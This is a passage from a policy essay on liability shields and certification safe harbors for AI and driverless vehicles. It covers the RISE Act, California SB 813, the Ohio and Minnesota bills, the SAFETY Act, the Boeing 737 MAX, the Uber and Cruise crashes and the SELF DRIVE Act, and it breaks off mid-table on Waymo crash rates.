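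*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that after *Riegel*, approvals rose in product categories with high liability risk relative to those with low risk. Doctors also changed how they treated patients with devices, which Gentry and McMichael interpret as a sign that liability had moved from makers to physicians. Both results are consistent with makers and users responding to legal risk. However, even the closest studies do not measure whether approved devices became more dangerous after the decision. More approvals of risky devices could still benefit patients if fear of lawsuits had been keeping useful products off the market.

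Galasso and Luo confirm that lawsuits over fully approved devices dropped after 2008, compared with lawsuits over risky devices that the FDA had only cleared. They also find evidence in accident reports and patents that lawsuits push companies toward safer devices. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported for devices a company introduced during a mass lawsuit than for its earlier devices, and a still smaller share for devices it introduced afterwards. Companies also filed more patents that mentioned safety or product failures while the lawsuit lasted. These findings suggest that *Riegel* removed some of the pressure to make approved devices safer. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so they couldn't calculate injury rates.

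*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of a liability shield, because it studies types of medical device that lost one. When the FDA moved some types from its middle risk class to its lowest, makers no longer needed its clearance to sell them, and they lost a legal defense that clearance had often given them in the 1990s. Reported hospitalizations then fell by 61% to 71% relative to similar devices that stayed in their class. Deaths seem to have fallen too, though each type had previously averaged only about one death every five years.

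Rogers attributes the improvement to the loss of legal protection. Larger companies, which have more to lose in court, showed the clearest gains. Smaller companies can escape large judgments through bankruptcy, and their devices improved less. Devices deregulated in a later round, in 2015, had no legal protection left to lose, and their safety didn't change. That comparison is the paper's best evidence because it separates the effect of losing the shield from the effect of less review.

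The result may not extend to pacemakers or to new kinds of AI. The FDA had chosen device types with few reported harms, and Rogers finds that older, better-understood types did best after deregulation. Most of the counts are also not adjusted for how often doctors used the devices, though the pattern held for the 15 types where Rogers could make that adjustment. Lawsuits may be a good substitute for review when the ways a product fails are already well known, but a company that fears a lawsuit over a new product may not know what to fix.

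### The RISE Act and professional users

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, would conditionally shield AI developers from civil lawsuits when a "learned professional," such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it becomes law first.

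To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the system's behavior, including the hidden text it receives before a user's question. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failures.

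These conditions would make the RISE Act a safe harbor, since a developer that didn't meet them would stay liable. A developer that acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct would also stay liable. The bill would preserve state claims over fraud, knowing misrepresentation and anything outside professional use. A person who took medical advice directly from a chatbot could still sue its developer. The bill wouldn't cover a driverless car either, because a passenger isn't a professional serving a client.

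Even so, the protection is broad. The bill's definition of an error includes a false or incomplete answer that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. The immunity would therefore cover ordinary carelessness. A developer could foresee a dangerous mistake, fail to fix it and remain immune unless its conduct was reckless.

The bill does not require the product to be accurate, so a developer could publish honest figures showing that its system is often wrong and still qualify. The bill's standard for the model card depends partly on what "industry peers" publish, so a poor card might be good enough if every company's testing were poor. No agency would check the documents before the product went on sale.

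The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for harm that the missing update caused after those 30 days. A client hurt in the second week might have no claim against a developer that already knew of the fault, unless a court considered its silence reckless.

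The argument for the bill resembles the aircraft case. Professionals have training and a duty to their clients, and they would learn from the developer's documents what the product can't do. If a hospital learned from a model card that one diagnostic program makes half as many serious mistakes as another, it could pay more for the better one. Developers would then have a reason to improve even without the threat of a lawsuit. This depends on test results that reflect the hospital's own patients.

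Professionals can't always check the system's work. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a few minutes, but a doctor can't easily check a program that finds patterns no human can see in a scan, and automation bias may stop the doctor from trying. A doctor who accepts a bad recommendation usually risks a malpractice suit and a damaged reputation, while a pilot who neglects an old plane may also die in it.

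Patients and legal clients would bear whatever loss remained. They could still sue the professional, but they would normally have to show carelessness. If any competent doctor would have trusted the program, the patient might recover nothing from the doctor and be unable to sue the developer. The patient probably didn't choose the program, and the bill wouldn't require anyone to mention that the doctor was using it. In that respect the patient is more like someone on the ground beneath an old plane, whose right to sue the 1994 aircraft law preserved, than like the plane's pilot.

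## Certificates and safe harbors: protection in exchange for compliance

The RISE Act would protect developers who publish certain documents, but nobody would check those documents before the product went on sale. A safe harbor based on certification adds someone to do the checking.

Certificates and safe harbors give developers legal protection in exchange for meeting a standard. A regulator, an industry group or the certifier itself writes the standard. A checker, often one that the developer chooses and pays, then assesses whether the developer meets it. The checker may examine the developer's process, such as whether engineers log faults and who can block a release, or it may measure how often the product fails. A developer that passes gets legal protection, which can range from a certificate that a jury may consider to full immunity. The certifier can later withdraw the certificate,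 for example if the product changes or hurts someone.

### How California's protection shrank

State Senator Jerry McNerney's *Senate Bill No. 813* (California Legislature, 2025) originally offered almost complete immunity for certified AI products. Under the March 2025 text, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify products, each under its own plan. If a certified product injured someone, certification would have been a defense to any claim except intentional misconduct. According to the bill's findings, certification would "build societal trust", and less litigation risk would encourage investment.

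*SB 813* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that text, gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable. The committee's staff added that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about one might make the harm seem intentional.

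The state would also have had little control over the certifiers. The attorney general would have had to approve at least one certifier, could not have changed its plan, and would have learned about its independence from the certifier's own audit. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify.

McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. An injured person could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have changed fairly little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, had argued that developers needed no special rule because a developer that met a good standard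 could already use that fact in court to show it had been careful.

The bill then stalled in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, which held it on May 23, 2025, according to the legislation tracker Plural Policy (2025). The committee's *SB 813* (2025) had warned of unknown and possibly significant costs to the state. In October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said a new version would change the type of legal protection, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the provisions of the version rewritten in January 2026, and a presumption is no longer among them.

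That analysis gives no reason for the change. The most likely reason is that the protection cost the bill support without winning over the companies it would have protected. Consumer groups and trial lawyers opposed the bill, and so did the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, even when it offered immunity. The two business groups objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the limits on industry's role in the certifying bodies. After the presumption was removed, TechNet complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives."

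The enacted law, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains no presumption of care and provides only that an audit performed under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the July amendments added this clause. The fact that an audit took place is relevant, whatever the auditor found. A developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, and an injured person could cite faults that the auditor reported and the developer ignored.

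By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organizations, the auditors that the state recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. The agency must also state prominently on its website that it does not endorse any AI system. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

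The late amendments also changed what auditors check. The July version had two levels of standard, the higher one for products that achieved "demonstrable outcomes" in safety and reliability. A new seven-member state commission would have written both, and the Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. The enacted law dropped the commission and both levels. It defines an audit as a check of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law, and it sets no performance level that an AI system must reach. The check is therefore weak, as is the reward for passing it.

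The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, made a reasonable argument for private certifiers when it told the Assembly that technical rules written into a statute can be obsolete before they take effect, whereas an expert body can keep revising its standards. Freedman told Axios that the result would be "a system of less risk than the industry standard." On this view, the state offers companies legal protection in exchange for meeting a stricter standard than the law requires. The public benefits only if that standard prevents more harm than the lost lawsuits would have.

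### Stronger protection in Ohio and Minnesota

Two other states' bills kept the protection that California dropped. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, the attorney general would license private verifiers, and companies could choose to use one. If a verified product injured someone, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable. This presumption would be far harder to overcome than California's.

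The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant did something on a short list and that this caused the injury. The list includes reckless or willful misconduct, misleading the verifier, hiding newly identified risks and failing to make a correction that the verifier ordered. Ordinary carelessness is not on it. A developer that never ran an obvious test would be protected if the verifier never asked for it, because the developer would not have hidden a risk or disobeyed an order.

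Ohio's bill would also raise the standard of proof to "clear and convincing" evidence. Suppose a jury thinks it 65% likely that a developer hid a known fault and that the fault caused the injury. That would be enough in an ordinary civil case, where the injured person needs only to show that a claim is more likely true than not, but it probably wouldn't be under the bill, although courts don't attach a number to "clear and convincing." Most of the evidence would also be in the developer's files.

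In other ways, Ohio's bill is more careful than California's first version. The presumption covers only risks that the verifier was licensed to check and did check. If a chatbot was verified only against encouraging self-harm, the presumption would not apply if its advice on drug doses poisoned someone. A verifier would also have to propose measurable results, with a baseline and a target for each, so the bill does address how products perform. However, the verifier would choose those measures itself, and the attorney general would judge only whether they were adequate. A verifier could later change its methods as soon as it gave notice, and the attorney general would have six months to object.

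The protection depends on whether the product was verified at the time of the injury. If a hundred people are hurt before the verifier withdraws the certificate, the developer keeps its protection against their claims and loses it only for later injuries.

Ohio's bill would also punish the verifier. The attorney general would have to revoke its license if a product it had verified caused material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent. This looks strict, perhaps impractically so. Suppose a verifier has approved 50 products, each with a 2% chance of causing such harm in a year. The chance that at least one does is

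$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

A good verifier with many clients would therefore qualify for revocation in most years. The bill lets the attorney general give the verifier a chance to fix the problem first, and this would probably become the usual practice. A verifier could also protect itself by turning away risky products or by defining the harm it checks for very narrowly.

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), as introduced in March, is nearly the same but gives the attorney general's role to the state's commerce commissioner. It creates a presumption against liability but doesn't explain how an injured person could overcome it. A court would have to decide whether the presumption was as weak as California's or as strong as Ohio's, and until then neither developers nor injured people would know how much protection a certificate gave.

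### A federal draft that protects the auditor

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June as a discussion draft, to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Section 112 would require companies that develop the most advanced AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a federally licensed auditor to review their safety practices twice a year.

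Section 112 protects the auditor from lawsuits, but not the developer. If a model reviewed by a licensed auditor caused a catastrophe, people could sue the auditor only over a death or serious injury caused by the auditor's willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.

Immunity for auditors makes some sense, because an auditor earns a fee but could face claims for billions of dollars. A similar imbalance drove DuPont out of the implant market. Without protection, few qualified auditors might take the work. But the immunity also covers careless audits, so an auditor's main remaining reasons to be thorough are to protect its license and reputation.

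Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal proposal so far for governing advanced AI, but he opposes passing it as written because it would displace too many state laws. He also finds a gap in section 112. The government could fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it is unclear what would happen to one that cooperated fully and then ignored the auditor's advice. Both section 112 and the audits would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

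### The SAFETY Act: an older version of the exchange

Congress had already tied legal protection to government approval. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies feared they could go bankrupt if their security products failed to stop an attack. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets them apply to the Department of Homeland Security for legal protection in advance.

The department reviews the product, including evidence of whether it works, and considers whether the company would probably withhold it without protection. If the department approves the product, it sets the amount of insurance the company must carry, which also caps the company's liability for a terrorist attack. Punitive damages are not available. If the product passes a further review of its design and safety, the company is presumed to have a complete defense, which an injured person can overcome only by showing fraud or willful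 misconduct in the application.

The state AI bills lack two of these conditions. Ohio's bill would protect developers whether or not they needed protection to sell their products, so it would cover many products that were coming to market anyway. It also would not require insurance. Under the SAFETY Act, by contrast, if a company carries $50 million of insurance and an attack causes $300 million of losses for which it would otherwise be liable, its victims can at least share the $50 million.

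The department has approved hundreds of products and services, including the National Football League's guidelines for stadium security. These approvals show that companies value the protection, but not how many products would have stayed off the market without it, let alone whether the approved ones made anyone safer.

The SAFETY Act has hardly been tested in court because it applies only to acts of terrorism, which are rare. The closest case followed the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas music festival. MGM Resorts, which owned the site, had hired a security company with SAFETY Act certification. In 2018 MGM sued many of the survivors, asking courts to rule that the Act barred claims against it. The Department of Homeland Security had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any court decided the question.

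| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Private body approved by the state | The developer's care, judged by the body's own plan | Defense to everything except intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, as enacted | Private auditor | Internal controls and processes | The audit is one piece of evidence |
| Ohio HB 628 | Private body licensed by the state | Procedures, and results against targets the body proposes | Presumption against liability, hard to overcome |
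| Minnesota SF 4636 | Private body licensed by the state | Much the same as in Ohio | Presumption against liability, strength unclear |
| Federal draft, section 112 | Private auditor licensed by the federal government | The developer's safety practices | None for the developer; near-immunity for the auditor |
| SAFETY Act of 2002 | Department of Homeland Security | The product's effectiveness, and for some its safety | Liability capped at the company's insurance, or a fuller defense |

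### What people think a certificate means

Process certificates are attractive because a company's process is easier to check than its product's reliability. An auditor can find out in a few weeks whether the company logs faults, trains its staff and names someone who can stop a release, while measuring how often a rare failure happens may take years of use.

A good process probably helps, since a company that records faults is more likely to fix them. But two companies with equally good procedures can sell products that perform very differently. For example, one might sell a diagnostic program that misses one tumor in ten, and the other a program that misses one in a hundred. If both companies log every miss and review the log each month, both would pass the same process audit, and a hospital that saw only the certificates could not tell the programs apart.

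Some evidence suggests that people trust certified AI more. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk et al., 2023) surveyed a representative sample of 302 people and interviewed another 12. The survey described AI systems in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A certification label raised both people's trust and their stated willingness to use the system, and the effect was larger when the stakes were higher.

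In the interviews, people found that a label could ease their worries about data, such as whether a company would protect their privacy. Worries about how well the AI performed were harder to address. That is a little troubling because the label increased trust most in high-stakes situations, where poor performance would do the most damage.

The finding seems to conflict with the experiment by Tausch and colleagues, in which certification hardly changed trust in an automated financial adviser. The two studies used different labels and tasks, so both could be right. Scharowski and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and a label that makes someone willing to try a system may matter much less after the system's first visible mistake. But users can't see many AI failures, and in those cases a label could keep raising trust for a long time.

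### Who applies for a certificate

Even an honestly issued certificate can mislead if untrustworthy companies are more likely to apply for it. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) studied the "trust" seals that websites bought to reassure visitors about privacy. It compared sites with and without seals using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

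A seal is worth more to a site that visitors have reason to doubt, so if the issuer checks very little, dubious sites will buy it eagerly, while a famous and reputable one may not bother. Edelman found that sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was stricter, were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 TRUSTe settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

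A certificate's value to buyers depends on how well the checker screens out careless developers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80 out of 100 developers are careful and 20 are careless. Half of the careful developers and all of the careless ones apply for a certificate, and every careful applicant passes. If the checker catches only a quarter of the careless applicants, it certifies 55 developers, of whom 15, or 27%, are careless. Only 11% of the uncertified developers are careless, so a buyer would do better to choose one of them. If the checker catches 90% of the careless applicants, 5% of certified developers are careless, compared with 31% of the rest.

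Legal protection could make this worse. Developers who expect the most lawsuits gain the most from a presumption against liability. Some will expect lawsuits because their field is dangerous, as with heart surgery, and others because their product is bad. The stronger the protection, the better the checker has to be at telling the two groups apart.

Most checkers also depend on the companies they check. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff warned that certifiers competing for clients would have an incentive to lower their standards. Bullock expects the same from Illinois's 2026 law, under which AI companies pay their auditors, and calls it a race to the bottom. California's new law forbids payment that depends on the result of an audit, but a developer that dislikes one auditor's findings can still hire a different auditor the next year.

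An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied factories that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the usual system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

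The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the payment. Pollution is also easier to recheck than the safety of an AI system. Still, the reform would cost little and would fit any of these bills. Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI auditors, with public or pooled funding so that they don't depend on any one developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the enacted California law, the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

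### When the maker helps certify itself: the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation goes further than any of these schemes by letting a manufacturer's own employees do much of the certifying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff and sometimes the expertise to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes selected employees of the manufacturer to approve work on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

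The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilot's command, based on a reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but it did not send certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. The inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots did not know it existed.

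In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the crew lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A September 2020 investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded reported feeling undue pressure from Boeing.

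The committee also noted that the FAA had found the plane compliant with its rules. It blamed the rules as well as Boeing, because two of these compliant planes had crashed within five months. A certificate can only be as good as its standard, and this standard allowed an assumption about pilot behavior that Boeing's own evidence contradicted, which is the same mistake as testing driver-assistance software without its driver.

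The FAA was also slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the planes could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

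None of this shows that delegated certification is generally unsafe. The FAA had used it in some form for decades while flying on American airlines became very safe, and the agency probably could not have certified modern airliners without relying on manufacturers' engineers. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf, and made it illegal for a manufacturer's managers to interfere with their work.

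## Driverless vehicles: exemptions, preemption and the safety record

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles and do not need federal approval before selling a model, whereas Boeing needed an FAA certificate for the 737 MAX. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes standards for parts such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and the manufacturer declares that each vehicle meets them. If a vehicle turns out to have a dangerous defect, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall.

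These standards don't cover how a car drives, which states have regulated because they license human drivers. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every federal standard without any federal official examining its software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the leading US operator, built most of its fleet this way, from ordinary electric Jaguars.

A car with no pedals or steering wheel doesn't meet some federal safety standards, so its maker needs an exemption. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker, usually for two years, if they are about as safe as compliant ones. The cap limits how much harm an unproven design can do. Amazon's Zoox got an exemption in the summer of 2026, according to Techdirt. Tesla deployed its Cybercab in Austin without going through that process, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Ann Carlson, a former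 acting head of the agency, took the investigation as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla."

States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, and their rules vary widely. California issues permits in stages. Texas barred its cities from regulating the cars in 2017 and only recently tightened its state rules. In Washington, D.C., lawmakers delayed a vote on allowing the cars in November 2026 amid worries about jobs and safety (Collins 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

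### Arizona's invitation and the death in Tempe

In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona ordered state agencies to take any steps needed to support the testing of self-driving cars. Companies did not have to show the state how they would test safely. The following year California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because Uber refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads."

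On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At the car's speed, that was about 350 feet away, several times its stopping distance.

The software classified Herzberg in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but waited another second, because Uber had built in a delay to stop false alarms from causing sudden braking. The car hit her at 39 mph.

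The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo ran 20 simulations of the crash with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber was relying on a human operator to catch what the software missed. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier and rarely checked the recordings of its operators at work. The first section described the same problem of inattentive drivers, but this operator was a paid professional.

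The board also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. It recommended that NHTSA require safety assessments from companies testing these cars and evaluate the submissions, but NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

### What Cruise left out

California's permit system also went wrong, but it was able to correct itself. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire chief had objected that the cars kept getting in her crews' way.

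Less than two months later, on October 2, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. According to the law firm it later hired to investigate, Cruise staff meant to play the full video but had connection problems, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. About 100 employees already knew of it. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

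On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled its 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission. GM ended the robotaxi business that December.

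The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company on which GM had spent billions. Losing the permits did far more damage. A state could punish dishonesty this severely only because Cruise needed its permission to keep operating. The main dispute over the federal bill now before Congress is how much of that permitting power the states should keep.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

The version of H.R. 7390 that the U.S. House of Representatives published in February would bar a maker from selling a driverless vehicle without a safety case, a document in which the maker argues that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would cover the vehicle's hardware and software, the conditions in which it can drive, the maker's hazard analyses and test results, and how the vehicle handles pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses.

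Under the bill, the maker would choose its own criteria for passing the tests. It would have to show NHTSA the safety case only if the agency asked, and it would not need NHTSA's approval. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety called this "problematic" at a hearing, Smart Cities Dive reported. The bill adopts half of what the NTSB recommended after the Tempe crash, since companies would have to write safety assessments but nobody would have to evaluate them.

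Congress has a stricter model in the BUILD America 250 Act, a transportation spending bill with a section on driverless trucks (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The bill would require truck makers to show that their vehicles perform at least as safely as those with a human driver. It would still require a human aboard trucks carrying hazardous cargo and buses carrying mainly children.

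The SELF DRIVE Act would displace only some state law, and the boundary is unclear. States could not prohibit a maker "in whole or in part" from selling a vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce once the maker had developed a safety case. States would keep their powers over traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections, congestion, insurance and general consumer protection.

California's operating permits fall between the two lists. Waymo runs its own cars and doesn't sell them, so the state could argue that a permit to carry passengers doesn't restrict sales. Waymo could reply that barring its cars from the streets keeps them out of commerce. A court would have to decide. Even if it ruled against the permits, a state might still revoke registrations, as California did to Uber in 2016, though the maker would probably argue that this amounts to a ban.

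The bill would also create a national repository for crash data. Makers would generally have 30 days to report crashes that involve, for example, a death, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian. The repository would replace NHTSA's existing order, which requires reports of the most serious crashes within five days. States could see the data but could no longer demand their own crash reports.

The repository would improve on the current system by collecting mileage every quarter. A crash count means little without the number of miles driven, and the public now depends on companies to volunteer that figure. But the requirement would expire after five years, just when several companies might have driven enough miles for their crash rates to be compared. The repository would also omit incidents in which a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching it. Representative Lori Trahan said at the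 January hearing that Congress needed more data on such stoppages.

The 2017 version of the Act would have raised the cap on exempted vehicles, eventually to 100,000 a year for each maker. The 2026 version leaves the cap unchanged but makes it matter much less. It bars federal standards from requiring manual controls in a car designed never to have a human driver, as long as passengers can order the car to stop safely and then get out. It also opens an existing exemption for test vehicles to more companies and lets NHTSA allow those vehicles to carry paying passengers. The agency could limit the number of cars, their mileage and their revenue to keep a test from becoming a full launch.

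The Act is not a liability shield, because complying with its safety-case and reporting rules "does not exempt a person from liability at common law," the judge-made law behind most injury suits. Current federal law has a similar clause, but courts have still blocked some lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court blocked the suit because federal regulators had deliberately let makers choose among different safety devices. A maker might use that reasoning to defeat a claim that its car needed a brake pedal. Defeating a claim that its software ran a red light would be much harder, because no federal rule permits that.

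### Twelve votes to eleven

The full House Energy and Commerce Committee passed the 2017 version 54 to 0, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Energy & Commerce Unanimously Passes AV Bill* (2017). Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat, had introduced its first draft with Latta. On February 10, 2026, she and every other Democrat on the subcommittee voted against the new version, so it advanced by a single vote, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026).

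Supporters argued that driverless cars would save lives by removing human error. Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee, told Bloomberg Government that human error causes most crashes. This argument is weaker than it sounds because software also makes errors. The Uber car detected Herzberg but did not brake, whereas an attentive human would have. Comparing how often software and people err requires crash records.

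They also argued that companies can't grow under fifty sets of rules. Jeff Farrah, who heads an industry association, said the bill offered "the regulatory certainty needed to scale deployment nationwide." This argument is stronger for trucks that cross several states than for taxis that stay in one city. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that states are writing their own rules for trucks amid public wariness and at least some litigation.

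Opponents objected mainly to thin reporting requirements and to the loss of state authority, a concern that the National Governors Association raised. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a lobbying group, called the bill "deeply flawed legislation." The subcommittee voted weeks after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

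The SELF DRIVE Act has not visibly moved since, and the tracker Congress Docket still shows it at the subcommittee stage. The full committee did approve a companion bill on vehicle safety by 48 votes to 1, but Peters and colleagues note that it has no major provisions on driverless cars. Committee leaders hoped to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to the transportation bill, which was still unfinished in November. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the House transportation committee next year, has said he won't start the transportation bill from scratch, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). The SELF DRIVE Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Any successor will need new dates because the deadline for the data repository was September 30, 2026.

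### Pedals first, driving tests later

Meanwhile, NHTSA is doing part of what the bill would do. In 2026 it proposed dropping requirements for gear displays, windshield wipers and defrosters in cars without manual controls. In June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for these cars too. They would still have to stop within the same distance as any other car, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. These changes are sensible in themselves, since a car without a human driver doesn't need a brake pedal.

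But the agency also expects that makers may no longer need individual exemptions once it finishes these rules, in which case the cap of 2,500 cars a year would not apply to them. A company could then put 50,000 cars without manual controls on the road, and federal law would require proof that the brakes work but not that the software brakes when it should.

Rules on driving itself will take longer. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants the tests to be objective enough that a maker can know "with certainty" whether its car passes. Such tests are hard to write for driving. A tester can measure stopping distance on a track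 in an afternoon, but no set of tests can cover every version of a flooded underpass or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

In 2026, NHTSA also withdrew its proposed *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The voluntary program was meant to help the agency gather evidence on driverless cars, evaluate and oversee them, and tell the public more about their safety.

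### What the crash records show

The most detailed evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel through January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It compares Waymo's crash rates, based on the reports the company must file with NHTSA, with human crash rates estimated from police records and adjusted to match the places and types of road where Waymo operates.

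| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, two vehicles at an intersection | 96% lower | 87% to 99% lower |
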